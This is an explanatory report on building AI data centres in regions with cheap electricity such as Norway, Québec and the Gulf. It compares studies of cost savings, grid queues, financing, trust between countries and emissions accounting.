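# Siting data centres where energy is cheap: what host regions gain, lose and control

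## What does a data centre need, and where is energy cheap?

A data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of computers that store data and run calculations for people elsewhere. Artificial intelligence (AI) needs far larger data centres than earlier internet services did, and companies increasingly put them in places with abundant cheap electricity, such as northern Norway, Iceland, the Canadian province of Québec and the Persian Gulf states. Most users live outside these places, and fibre-optic cables carry their requests to the site and the results back. This practice is called computation transfer because it sends computing work to where power is available, instead of sending power to where the users are. The host region is the country or province where the data centre stands and draws its power, wherever its owners and users are. Compute means the capacity to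 run calculations, here mostly on AI chips.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used figures on data centres' electricity use. Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The world used 28,600 TWh in total that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres accounted for about 1.7%. In April 2026 the agency expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030. Its World Energy Outlook of November 2026 puts the figure at about 1,000 TWh, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). That number comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA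 warns* (2026), so it depends on what governments now say they will do.

Forecasts beyond 2030 vary widely. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) has cases for 2035 that range from about 700 TWh, if companies adopt AI slowly and supplies stay tight, to more than 1,700 TWh. In 2030, data centres would use only around 3% of the world's electricity, but their demand is difficult to manage because it is concentrated in a few places. The same IEA analysis expects the United States and China to account for nearly 80% of the growth to 2030. Within any country, a few districts carry most of the load.

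### What a site consumes

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of power use, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that a one-megawatt load uses in an hour. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW), and a million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour. Traditional data centres draw between 10 and 25 MW, while big AI sites can exceed 100 MW. A 100 MW site running at full power all year uses 100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 MWh. The IEA's *Artificial intelligence* equates this with the yearly consumption of 100,000 households, which implies almost 9 MWh per home. In a country where homes use half as much, the site would use as much electricity as 200,000 homes. The world's data centres used about as much electricity in 2025 as 550 such sites would at full power.

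Data centres usually draw less power than their rating. Operators fill the halls with servers over months or years, and the IEA notes that they often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, more land than 450 football pitches and $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks such projects through satellite images and permits. Its overview page, *AI data centers*, shows that the record for computing power draw at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

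Servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre, according to the IEA, and storage and networking equipment use up to 5% each. Cooling's share varies most, from about 7% at efficient sites run by the largest cloud companies to over 30% at less efficient ones that firms run for themselves. Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, and AI equipment concentrates that heat in a small space. The IEA expects that by 2027 a single AI rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households. Cold outside air helps remove the heat, which is one attraction of the Nordic countries, but it can save at most 7% of the electricity at sites where cooling already uses only that much.

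Many sites cool their equipment by evaporating water. Others recirculate liquid in a closed loop and cool it with air, which saves water but generally uses more electricity, especially in hot weather. The choice is therefore harder for a desert region than for a cold one. Phoenix, Arizona, is starting to reach the limits of both its power and its water after several years of very fast growth, according to the 2026 index from the market-research firm DC Byte, as summarised in *Power eclipses fibre in AI data centre race* (Malinga, 2026).

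Operators want electricity at every hour. AI chips are expensive and lose value quickly, so an idle data centre costs its owner money even when it uses no power. Batteries and backup generators cover the rare outage. The load looks steady over a day, but the IEA describes repeated swings of more than half a site's rated server capacity within one second, as thousands of chips start and stop together. On-site batteries can absorb these swings before they reach the grid.

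### Why distance matters little for some work

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, roughly two thirds of its speed in empty space. Every 100 km of cable adds about one millisecond (a thousandth of a second) to a round trip. London is some 2,000 km from northern Norway in a straight line, so a round trip between them takes at least 20 milliseconds or so. Between London and Abu Dhabi, some 5,500 km apart, it takes at least about 55. The total wait between request and response, called latency, is longer in practice because cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment along them adds delay.

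Distance from users hardly affects the training of an AI model. In training, thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. The chips must be close together because they constantly exchange data, but they can be far from users because no one is waiting for a response during training.

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, varies more in how much delay it can tolerate. A chatbot takes seconds to write a reply and an AI agent may work on a task for an hour, so neither user would notice another 50 milliseconds. Delay does matter for automated trading, and *The choice of locations for data centres and AI*, by the consultancy Frontier Economics, lists some financial and video services as sensitive to it. Akamai, which sells computing close to users and so has an interest in the matter, divides the work into three layers: training at very large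 central sites, large-scale inference in regional data centres, and real-time decisions on small machines near the user. According to a white paper published by Broadband Breakfast, an American telecoms news service, inference depends far more on the network than on power. That is hard to reconcile with current practice, since virtually all AI compute, including inference, runs in centralised data centres, according to the energy news site Latitude Media. The site adds that services such as self-driving cars may move some of it towards cities.

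Of the 21 big AI sites that companies are building in the United States, 19 lie no more than 65 km from a city with 100,000 or more inhabitants, according to *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026). This is weaker evidence of closeness to users than it may seem, because Abilene has more than 100,000 inhabitants but is over 200 km from Fort Worth. A town of that size offers workers, roads and a substation. DC Byte finds that access to electricity has overtaken fibre as the main factor in siting. Its clearest example is the Malaysian state of Johor, where data centre capacity grew from under 10 MW to roughly 1 GW in around four years. Johor offered power and land, and it is next to Singapore, an established market.

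Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) project in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* that North America, Western Europe and the Asia–Pacific will hold more than 90% of the leading firms' AI compute. They used language models to sort company reports, policy papers and news about six American companies, so that share may barely reflect state-backed builders in the Gulf or China.

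### Four reasons why energy is cheap

Electricity is cheap for one or more of four main reasons: local hydropower or geothermal power exceeds demand, transmission lines are too weak to carry power away, wind or solar output would otherwise go unused, or fuel is subsidised. Other customers would have bought much of this power if no data centre had come, so a low price alone does not show that it is unwanted.

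Hydroelectric and geothermal plants have no fuel costs. Most of the expense is in building them, and an old dam goes on producing electricity at low cost for decades. Norway, Iceland and Québec have a lot of this capacity and small populations. A region's power surplus is the electricity it generates in a year beyond what it uses, which it could export. Norway and Québec sell their surplus to neighbours by cable, and a reservoir lets its owner hold water back for a dry winter or a better price. Iceland has no cable to another country, so its generators have to sell at home, but aluminium smelters there compete for the same electricity.

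Weak transmission lines can also hold prices down. Suppose a northern region has 500 MW to spare and the line to the south can carry 300 MW. The other 200 MW has no buyer, so the local price drops until some generators stop. A 100 MW data centre in the north could run entirely on that 200 MW, but a 400 MW data centre would take half of its supply from electricity the region used to export. The amount that can't be exported changes with the season and the weather, and a second line to the south would let the region sell it there.

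Wind and solar output depends on the weather. When it exceeds what the grid can use or carry, the grid operator orders some farms to switch off, which is called curtailment. The curtailed power has no other buyer, but it is available only in scattered hours. In a region that curtailed wind for 1,000 hours a year, a 100 MW data centre could use at most 100,000 MWh of it, about 11% of its annual need. For the remaining hours, it would have to compete with other customers for ordinary supply, unless it had very large batteries or stopped work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that many AI tasks could move to other hours or places when prices change. Training can pause, but owners of expensive chips have a strong reason to keep them running.

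Subsidy explains part of the Gulf's low prices. Governments there have long supplied domestic power stations with gas or oil for less than it would fetch abroad. Electricity buyers pay little, and the state gives up the export income. How much it gives up depends on world prices and on whether the fuel can be shipped. In 2026, disruption to shipments of liquefied gas through the Strait of Hormuz drove prices in Asia and Europe to their highest levels since 2022–23, according to the IEA. Chen and colleagues also point to tax incentives and easily available land, both unrelated to spare power, as reasons AI companies look to the Middle East.

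### Price zones, grid queues and ownership

A price zone is an area with a single wholesale electricity price, the price at which generators sell to large buyers and retailers. Norway has five. While the lines between two zones have spare capacity, traders buy power in the cheaper zone and sell it in the more expensive one until the prices are equal. Once the lines are full, traders can't move any more power and the prices diverge, which is why power is cheaper in the northern region in the example above than in the south. A new data centre in the cheaper zone adds demand there and, if it is large enough, raises the price for itself and its neighbours. Today's price in a zone therefore does not reliably predict what a new one-gigawatt data centre would pay.

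A data centre can use cheap grid power only if it can connect to the grid. The grid queue is the list of projects waiting for permission to do so. Engineers must check whether the existing lines and transformers can take the new load, and often the network company has to build more before it can approve the connection. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, by Epoch AI's count, but power lines generally take longer. The growing number of data-centre projects is itself delaying connections, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Many of these projects will never go ahead, so the queue is a poor forecast of demand, but each application still takes up engineers' time and may reserve capacity that a factory or housing estate needs. A region can have both a power surplus and a long queue, as Norway does, because the surplus is measured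 over a year, while the queue depends on how much power particular lines can carry at the busiest hour.

Governments and grid companies have several ways to ration connections. Frontier Economics notes that Britain gives priority to data centres in its designated AI growth zones. Around Dublin, developers increasingly have to provide their own generators and build where the network has spare capacity, according to DC Byte. The IEA recommends non-firm connections, which let a site connect sooner in return for using less power when the grid is strained.

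The company that applies for the connection is often not the one that uses the computers. An owner holds the building and equipment, an operator runs them, and a tenant rents the compute. One company can fill all three roles, but often three companies from three countries do, and the building and the chips inside it may have different owners. When Epoch AI counts sites, it therefore treats nearby buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator. This division of roles determines whom a host government can tax, whom it can order to reduce power use, and who can switch off a customer.

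Companies, host governments and residents disagree about savings, shortages and control. They dispute the savings because electricity is only part of the cost of AI computing, and a site's effect on emissions depends on which power stations meet the extra demand. On shortages, supporters see a data centre as a buyer for power that had no outlet, while opponents think it competes with local industry and households for electricity and grid connections. Control is disputed because a data centre gives the host region something that foreign companies need and cannot easily move, but the chips, software and customers may all be subject to another country's law.

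## How much does cheap energy save?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much cheap energy saves, but most of the disagreement disappears when both calculations include the cost of AI chips. In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) calculate that transferring computation would cut the construction cost of new data centres by 44–47% and their energy cost by 17–20%. In the World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) calculates that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12–20% between countries, and that cheap power seldom brings a country export customers.

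### What cheaper power saves at one site

Suppose a 150 MW data centre holds 100,000 AI chips. This size is realistic, since Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, put the peak demand of a 100,000-chip facility at about 131 MW. The chips and their servers cost $4 billion, which the owner writes off over five years at $800 million a year. At full power all year, the site uses 150 MW × 8,760 hours = 1,314,000 MWh. If electricity costs $50 less per MWh than at another location, the owner saves about $66 million a year, or 8% of the yearly cost of the chips and servers.

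The table adds a $1.2 billion building that lasts 20 years, and uses assumed power prices of $80 per MWh in one place and $30 in the other.

| Yearly cost of the illustrative site, $ million | Power at $80 per MWh | Power at $30 per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 800 | 800 |
| Electricity | 105 | 39 |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 965 | 899 |

Power that is more than 60% cheaper lowers the total by about 7%. The percentage would be smaller if the table included staff, maintenance and interest. At the higher power price, the chips in the table cost between seven and eight times as much as the electricity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, cites a similar estimate from the investment firm New Street Research, which puts the yearly write-off of computing equipment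 at about seven times the cost of electricity. The relative saving depends on how long the chips last. If the owner replaces them after four years, they cost $1 billion a year and the power saving is worth less than 7% of that, rising to 10% of their yearly cost if they last six years.

Supporters of siting by energy price can fairly reply that chips cost roughly the same everywhere, so the $800 million does not affect where the owner builds. Electricity is one of the few large costs that depend on location, and saving $66 million a year for twelve years is worth about $550 million today at a 6% discount rate. Cheap power also matters more as chips age. Each chip in the example accounts for 1.5 kilowatts of the site's demand, so running it for an hour costs 12 cents in electricity at the more expensive site and 4.5 cents at the cheaper one. Neither amount matters much while a chip rents for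 $2.40 an hour, the market price that Newkirk and colleagues use. But if newer chips pushed the rent for an old one below 12 cents an hour, the owner at the more expensive site would switch it off, while the owner at the cheaper site could keep it running.

### How Qu and colleagues reach 44–47%

Qu and colleagues start with the locations of 12,445 existing clusters of data centres. They combine four IEA scenarios for growth to 2030 with nine climate-policy scenarios, which change how much wind and solar power each grid contains, to get 36 versions of 2030.

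They then estimate what a data centre costs to build in each of more than 4,000 regions, in dollars per watt of power it can supply to computing equipment. The estimate covers the building, cooling machinery, electrical and backup systems, and contractors' fees, but not servers, network hardware or AI chips. Costs vary with local conditions. For example, an unreliable grid requires more backup equipment, and a remote region may need a new fibre link. If a data centre generates its own electricity, the estimate also includes the power plant and its land. As a check, they compare their results with other published estimates for 51 established markets and find an overall difference of 11.5%.

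Next, they exclude regions where investors would be unlikely to recover their money. An optimisation program then works out how much capacity to put in each remaining region. It minimises

Z = C + λU

where C is the yearly cost of building and running the world's new data centres, U is the capacity that still has no power connection, and λ is a penalty on each unit of U. Because of the penalty, the program accepts a more expensive site when that gets more capacity connected. Every solution has to balance electricity supply and demand hour by hour, and to stay within limits on power lines, water, land and delay.

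Work that is sensitive to delay has a limit of 100 milliseconds per round trip. After the authors' allowances for indirect cable routes and processing time, the data centre can be about 7,900 km from the user, so London could use a site in Abu Dhabi. The authors assume that 5% of computing, such as the control of robots, has to stay near its users. Sending a gigabyte of data takes about 0.06 kilowatt-hours, which costs about half a cent at $80 per MWh.

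This study compares computation transfer with what companies do now when the grid near their preferred location is full, which is to wait for new lines or build their own power plants beside the data centre. Even after such local expansion, 10–15% of the world's data-centre capacity would still be waiting for a connection in 2030. Computation transfer would connect more than 95% of this delayed capacity and avoid the need for 34–67 GW of new transmission lines. It would also lower total emissions, though not on every route.

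The large saving in construction cost comes from comparing relocated data centres with ones in congested hubs that have private power plants. In the slowest-growth scenario, data centres with their own plants cost $17.7 per watt, and relocated ones cost $9.6. Part of the $8.1 difference is the cost of the power plant. A relocated data centre that connects to the grid does not buy a plant, but it helps to pay for other companies' plants through its electricity price. The saving on energy is smaller because it accounts for those payments. The average cost of a unit of electricity, including the cost of the plants that generate it, falls by 17–20%.

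In the slow-growth scenario, Canada receives 46.7% of the relocated capacity and Norway 17.8%. With faster growth, good sites become scarce. Canada's share drops to 29.3%, and much of the European capacity that the Nordic countries can no longer take goes to the Middle East. Even in the Nordic countries, more than 60% of the new capacity generates its own electricity. Those data centres would depend on plants that don't exist yet, so the Nordic result only partly reflects an existing power surplus.

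The claim about connections is weakest for Canada, the largest recipient. Qu and colleagues map the main transmission lines inside 24 countries, including Norway and the United States, but treat every other country's grid, including those of Canada and the Gulf states, as a single point. In the model, power from any Canadian dam can therefore reach any Canadian site, without the bottlenecks that make electricity cheap in one part of a country and scarce in another. A more detailed map of Canada's grid might leave more of the capacity unconnected.

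Assumptions about delay matter less. Cutting the limit from 100 to 50 milliseconds raises the share of delayed capacity that stays unconnected by only around three per cent. Politics could matter much more, because the program assumes a single planner minimising cost for the whole world. In practice, each host government decides what it will accept. The analysis also leaves out energy security and data security.

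### Lokshin's model of trade in compute

Lokshin studies which countries could sell compute to others. He uses a Ricardian model, a type economists have long applied to trade in goods. In the model, each country produces compute at its own cost, up to a limit, and buyers choose whoever can deliver it most cheaply.

Lokshin's calculation for 85 countries starts with the cost of a GPU-hour, which is one hour of running a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI work. This cost is made up of electricity, hardware and the building, and the local temperature affects how much cooling the chips need. Lokshin then corrects for energy subsidies, which matters for places like the Gulf. Where a government sells power below cost, the model uses a price that would cover the cost of supply.

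The next cost is delivery, which adds nothing to training at any distance but rises with latency for inference. Trade economists call this an iceberg cost because, as with a cargo of ice that partly melts on the way, the seller has to ship more than the buyer receives. Finally, Lokshin adds a sovereignty premium, the extra cost that a buyer attaches to compute in a country whose government or laws it does not trust. The premium depends on both the buyer's country and the data centre's, so the same data centre can look cheap to one neighbour and expensive to another.

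Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of a GPU-hour and sells at similar prices worldwide. Costs therefore vary between countries only in the remaining tenth or so, plus whatever financing and local conditions add, so the total spread is just 12–20%. Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers. When the model includes the sovereignty premium, almost all their exports disappear, because buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, don't trust them enough.

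A small premium is enough to cancel the saving. Suppose compute costs $1.00 in a country the buyer trusts and 85 cents in one it doesn't. Adding an 18% premium to the lower price brings it to about $1.00 and removes the reason to switch. Rich countries also make up most of the present market, so a supplier they distrust has few large customers left. High-income countries took an estimated 84% of American cloud computing exports in 2023, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025).

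The actual size of the premium is hard to know. *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) lists inputs that include electricity prices, measured delays between countries and rule-of-law rankings, but no prices from actual compute contracts. In the model, a modest premium is enough to stop the trade, but the model can't show that buyers apply a premium of that size. A large customer might also drop its objections if the offer were good enough.

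Another World Bank working paper gives more weight to a country's resources. Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues treat cloud computing as a standard commodity that every country can produce with the same technology, so countries specialise according to the inputs they have in abundance. By that reasoning, a country with plenty of cheap and reliable power has a natural advantage, which should grow as providers' services become more alike. This argument does not settle Lokshin's objection, because a hospital or a bank may regard two otherwise identical services differently if courts can demand its data in only one of the two host countries.

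### Adding the chips to the construction bill

Suppose 125 of the illustrative site's 150 MW reach the computing equipment and the rest goes to cooling and other uses. At $17.7 per watt, a data centre with its own power plant in a congested hub costs $2.2 billion to build. At $9.6 per watt, the relocated one costs $1.2 billion. The owner saves $1.0 billion, or 46%, as in Qu and colleagues' study. With $4 billion of chips in both places, the totals are $6.2 billion and $5.2 billion, so the same $1.0 billion is a saving of only 16%.

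The building outlasts the chips. If the owner installs three sets of chips during the building's life, each at the original price, the same $1.0 billion is 7% of total spending on construction and hardware. The energy saving is also small as a share of total cost. Cutting a $105 million yearly power bill by 17–20% saves $18–21 million, about 2% of the site's yearly cost.

Qu and colleagues' 46% reduction can decide where a property company builds if it leases the building to a tenant with its own chips, because the company pays for little besides construction. The tenant pays for the chips and sees a much smaller difference, depending on how much of the saving the landlord passes on. The saving also depends on the alternative to moving. A company that can get an ordinary grid connection near its customers doesn't need a private power plant, so it would save much less than $1.0 billion by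 moving.

Energy prices still matter when a buyer is choosing between countries that it trusts equally and where construction takes equally long, because chips cost the same in all of them. For a European company choosing between northern Norway and Germany, the price of power may be one of the biggest remaining differences. A few cents per kilowatt-hour matter much less when the choice is between Norway and a country with unfamiliar courts and expensive credit.

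### Why Kyrgyzstan has 5 MW

Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer of compute in Lokshin's ranking, but it has only 5 MW of data-centre capacity, less than one traditional data centre uses, and almost no foreign investment in the industry. Malaysia, India and Brazil, the developing countries that attract the most foreign investment in data centres, rank in the middle.

Financing explains a large part of this. The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and investors require, and a data centre needs billions of dollars before it earns anything. Lokshin compares the largest cloud companies from rich countries with operators in developing countries that raise money locally. A gap of 10 percentage points in their cost of capital adds about $0.29 to the cost of a GPU-hour, roughly four times the whole difference in electricity cost among the twenty cheapest producers.

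The illustrative site gives a similar answer. To repay a sum K in equal yearly instalments over N years at an interest rate r, a borrower pays

K × r(1 + r)^N / ((1 + r)^N − 1)

each year. For $4 billion of chips over five years, the payment is $950 million at 6% and $1,222 million at 16%. The difference of $272 million, spread over 100,000 chips and 8,760 hours, is about $0.31 per GPU-hour. Cheaper electricity saved the same site $66 million a year, so dear credit would cancel the benefit four times over.

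A foreign company could bring its own, cheaper capital. Qu and colleagues therefore test financing both at local rates and at the rate international AI investors require plus a charge for country risk. Foreign financing would narrow the 10-point gap but not close it, because investors want compensation for the risk that a government changes the rules or fails to honour a power contract. The company would also have to find customers for the compute. The World Bank counts large local demand among the conditions for successful investment in data centres, and exports face the sovereignty premium. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that export controls can create similar distrust even between allies.

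The lack of separate fibre routes is another weakness. Most of Central Asia's internet traffic passes through Russia, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports. Kazakhstan sends about 95% of its web traffic through Russian networks and has seventeen fibre lines to Russia but two to China. Kyrgyzstan shares this dependence because Kazakhstan lies between it and Russia. Large cloud companies want several physically separate routes so that a broken cable or a political dispute does not cut off a site. The lack of such routes deters investment, however cheap the electricity is.

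Norway, Iceland and Québec pose few of these problems for a European or North American buyer. Their courts and contracts are familiar, and investors lend there at ordinary rates. Lokshin's results therefore give little reason to doubt that such places can sell compute, though they suggest that hydropower alone would not have been enough to make that possible.

### What connecting a year earlier is worth

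Companies also move to places where they can open sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model the finances of a 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries over twelve years. In the United States, the project is worth roughly $10 billion after costs and taxes, including its estimated resale value. A one-year delay reduces this value by about $550 million, while doubling the electricity price reduces it by $441 million. On these figures, a company should be willing to pay twice the American power price to open a year sooner.

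The estimated cost of delay comes mostly from discounting future income at 6% a year, so $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth $10 billion ÷ 1.06 = $9.43 billion, a loss of $570 million. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the $10 billion figure, which assumes that a current-generation chip initially earns $10 an hour, that its owner can rent it out 70% of the time and that later generations are about as profitable. A 5% rise in revenue increases the project's value by about 8.5%, and a similar fall would presumably reduce it by about as much. If the AI market weakened, a year's delay would cost less and cheap electricity would become relatively more important.

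For the 150 MW example, the same method gives a loss of about $825 million for each year of delay. The cheaper power was worth about $550 million over twelve years, so a delay of around eight months would cancel that benefit. After tax, a somewhat shorter delay would cancel it, because a lower power bill also raises taxable profit.

Newkirk and colleagues put a higher value on time lost to delay. They multiply the number of idle chips by the hours of delay and the market rent of $2.40 per chip per hour. For a one-year delay at the illustrative site, this gives 100,000 × 8,760 × $2.40 = $2.1 billion, equal to 32 years of savings from cheaper power. They count the whole year's rent as lost, whereas Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat it as postponed. Their estimate suits a company whose chips have arrived but have no power, or one racing a competitor to train a new model. It is probably too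 high for a delay the owner knows about in advance, because companies usually take delivery of chips near the end of construction and can postpone the order.

Newkirk and colleagues use this value to compare ways of powering a data centre across the continental United States. In their model, a site with its own solar panels and batteries takes about two years to build, while a grid connection takes between two and a half and five years, depending on the state. Even with the most efficient design, this kind of solar power costs $270 per MWh in the Permian Basin of West Texas, compared with $55 for grid power in Houston. But when the value of lost computing time is included, solar is the cheapest choice in 85% of locations. That share falls to 55% if developers can build gas plants in three years instead of about four.

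Grid power is still the better choice where connections are quick. Maine has the fastest connections in the country, and East Texas and Georgia have three-year waits and industrial power prices below $60 per MWh. The exact shares should be treated with some caution, because the waiting time for data centres is estimated from the queue for new power plants, and the cost of grid upgrades is left out. Even so, at the median location the grid would be the better choice only if companies valued a chip-hour at less than $1.61, about a third below the market rent.

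Outside the United States the evidence is thinner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 22 months to begin operating in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. These figures average projects that wait for the grid and projects that start with their own generators, and for most countries they depend on a handful of examples. Their overall ranking puts the Emirates and the United States ahead of Finland and Canada, which have cheap power and cool climates. A hot climate costs an American site only about $60 million more than Finland's climate would, roughly a ninth of the cost of a year's delay.

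Early connection and low prices often go together, because a region with unused generation and a strong local grid can offer both. The first data centres to arrive may get a connection within months, but later ones join a queue, as in Norway. If a company at the back of the queue could open eight months sooner elsewhere, it would gain nothing by waiting for electricity that is $50 cheaper.

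## Does moving computing to clean power cut environmental harm?

Qu and colleagues estimate that moving new data centres away from today's hubs would cut their emissions by 38%, compared with building private power plants and new power lines around the hubs. In their model, new data centres emit 184.9 million tonnes of CO₂ in 2030 if companies stay near the hubs, and 114.8 million if they move. The real saving depends on which power stations run more when a data centre arrives. A site with low emissions can still damage rivers, pasture and water supplies.

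Two routes account for the saving. Moving data centres from the United States to Canada cuts emissions by 54.4 million tonnes a year, and moving them from central and western Europe to the Nordic countries cuts them by 20.9 million. The worldwide saving is only 70.1 million tonnes because some other moves increase emissions. Electricity for the networks that carry the data accounts for 13.1 million of the remaining 114.8 million tonnes, offsetting about a sixth of what the moves would otherwise save.

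Emissions in the Middle East and North Africa rise by 29.4 million tonnes a year. Some of these emissions would have occurred in Europe if the data centres had stayed there, so the change in world emissions from each move is a better guide to the overall effect. Moving data centres from Europe to North Africa adds 16.8 million tonnes to the world total, and moving them from Europe to the Middle East adds 1.39 million.

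Choosing sites by cost can increase emissions because the model has no separate charge for CO₂. Suppose a Gulf site costs $5 million a year less than a European one but emits 100,000 tonnes more. The model selects the Gulf site, although a charge above $50 a tonne would make the European one cheaper. In the model, the Arabian Peninsula attracts data centres because of its energy and cable connections, even though its grids emit much more CO₂ per MWh than those of the European regions it would serve.

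### Average and marginal emissions

Qu and colleagues appear to use average emissions for grid power, meaning a grid's total emissions divided by all the electricity it generates. They attribute the Canadian saving to a grid emission factor more than 60% below that of the United States, citing national figures from the think tank Ember, and they describe no method for identifying which plants respond to new demand. Marginal emissions come from the plants that run more because demand rose. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) points out that these plants generally have a different emissions rate from the average of all plants.

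A simple formula gives the marginal rate. *Emission-Aware Operation of Electrical Energy Storage Systems* (2025) applies it to a grid that runs on gas, hydropower and imports:

m = Σ λₙeₙ

Here λₙ is the share of an extra MWh that source n supplies, and eₙ is that source's emissions per MWh. The paper sets eₙ at 0.37 tonnes for gas and zero for hydropower. Suppose dams generate 90% of a grid's electricity and gas plants 10%, but the dams have no water to spare, so gas meets every increase in demand. The average emissions rate is then 0.037 tonnes per MWh, and the marginal rate is 0.37, ten times as much.

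The difference matters most for a region that exports power. Suppose a Norwegian data centre uses 1 TWh of hydropower a year that Norway would otherwise have sold abroad. The Norwegian Government's *A data centre industry for a greener future* gives an average of 49.7 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour for power used in Norway, so the data centre's emissions are 49,700 tonnes under average accounting. If gas plants abroad replace the missing exports, they emit 370,000 tonnes at 0.37 tonnes per megawatt-hour, over seven times as much. The true gap is probably wider, because the Norwegian figure covers the whole life cycle of power plants and the gas figure seems to cover only emissions from burning fuel.

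Suppose the company builds the same data centre in Germany instead. Norway exports its 1 TWh, the data centre uses 1 TWh, and gas plants still have to generate the difference. Total emissions are about the same in both cases, but average accounting would show a large benefit from choosing Norway. *The Norwegian Datacenter Industry 2023 2024*, published by the trade association Norwegian Data Center Industry, makes this comparison when it puts the carbon intensity of power in countries such as Germany and Britain at up to twelve times Norway's.

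Gas does not always replace lost exports. In a windy hour, the importing country might use wind power that it would otherwise have curtailed, and if that happened half the time, the 1 TWh would add 185,000 tonnes. The short-run evidence still favours the objection. The Danish Energy Agency considers averages poorly suited to measuring the effect of Danish policies abroad, because extra exports mostly displace coal and gas plants. Over time, higher prices may lead companies to build more wind and solar farms, which would reduce gas's share.

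The European Union caps emissions by requiring power stations to hold an allowance for every tonne they emit and limiting the number of allowances. If gas plants need more allowances because of a Norwegian data centre, other companies have to emit less. Partly for this reason, THEMA's *Electrification of the oil and gas sector* (2023), a study for Norway's offshore industry, treats the global effect of using more Norwegian power as disputed. But the cap would also cover a German data centre's extra demand, so it gives no climate reason to prefer Norway. The cap also offsets the extra emissions only if governments do not issue more allowances when the price rises.

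Companies that move computing work to reduce emissions can be misled by average emissions rates. *One number per hour is not enough* (2026) describes a simulated grid in which shifting data-centre demand according to marginal emissions rates reduced total emissions, while shifting it according to average rates left the total almost unchanged or slightly higher. Companies still use average rates in their emissions reports, and there is a reason to use them for dividing up responsibility. In the same simulation, accounting with marginal rates assigned customers more than twice the emissions that the system produced.

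Marginal rates are also unreliable for very large sites. A published rate describes the effect of a small change in demand, while supplying a gigawatt may take several different plants. *One number per hour is not enough* finds that on PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States, the marginal rate misstates the effect of a one-gigawatt change by a data centre in 60–83% of hours. Estimating the effect of a site that large properly requires simulating the grid with and without it. For the American data centres that Qu and colleagues move to Canada, the simulation would have to include Canadian hydropower exports to the United States, since losing them could cancel part of the 54.4-million-tonne saving.

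### Trapped power and additional supply

The objection fails when nobody else could have used the electricity. In the earlier example of a northern region whose line to the south is full, the 100 MW data centre runs entirely on trapped power, which the line cannot carry. The 400 MW data centre takes half its supply from power that would otherwise have been exported. If gas replaced those exports all year, emissions would rise by about 650,000 tonnes of CO₂. The same region can therefore be a much less clean place for a large data centre than for a small one.

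Hydropower with a reservoir is less likely than wind power to be trapped by a full export line. If the line is full at noon, the dam's owner can keep the water and export the electricity that night or the following month. A data centre that uses the hydropower at noon reduces those later exports. The power is trapped only if the reservoir would overflow, or if the line is full so often that the owner can never sell the stored energy. Spare capacity on an export cable does not guarantee that more power can be exported, because constraints inside a country's own grid can limit how much reaches the cable, as the Nordic Council of Ministers notes.

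Iceland exports no electricity, but a data centre there could still raise emissions elsewhere if it outbid an aluminium smelter for power and a coal-powered smelter made the metal instead.

The objection also fails when a data centre brings additional supply, meaning generation that would not have been built without its demand. If a company finances a new wind farm that produces 1 TWh a year and its data centre uses 1 TWh, the region can export as much as before. If the company instead buys the output of a fifty-year-old dam, it can report that it uses clean power, but the dam generates no more than before. A signed contract is therefore weak evidence of additional supply unless the plant needed that contract to get built.

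The benefit also depends on when the clean power is generated. On a grid with large reservoirs, dam owners can save water while the wind blows and release it when the wind drops, so a wind farm can cover a steady load fairly well. On a coal-heavy grid, a solar farm may generate as much electricity in a year as a data centre uses, while coal plants still supply the data centre every night.

In the model by Qu and colleagues, most new Nordic data centre capacity has its own power plants, which weakens the objection there. But these plants count as additional only if nobody would have built them to supply the grid. Good wind sites and permits are limited, so a data centre's wind farm could displace one that would have served other customers.

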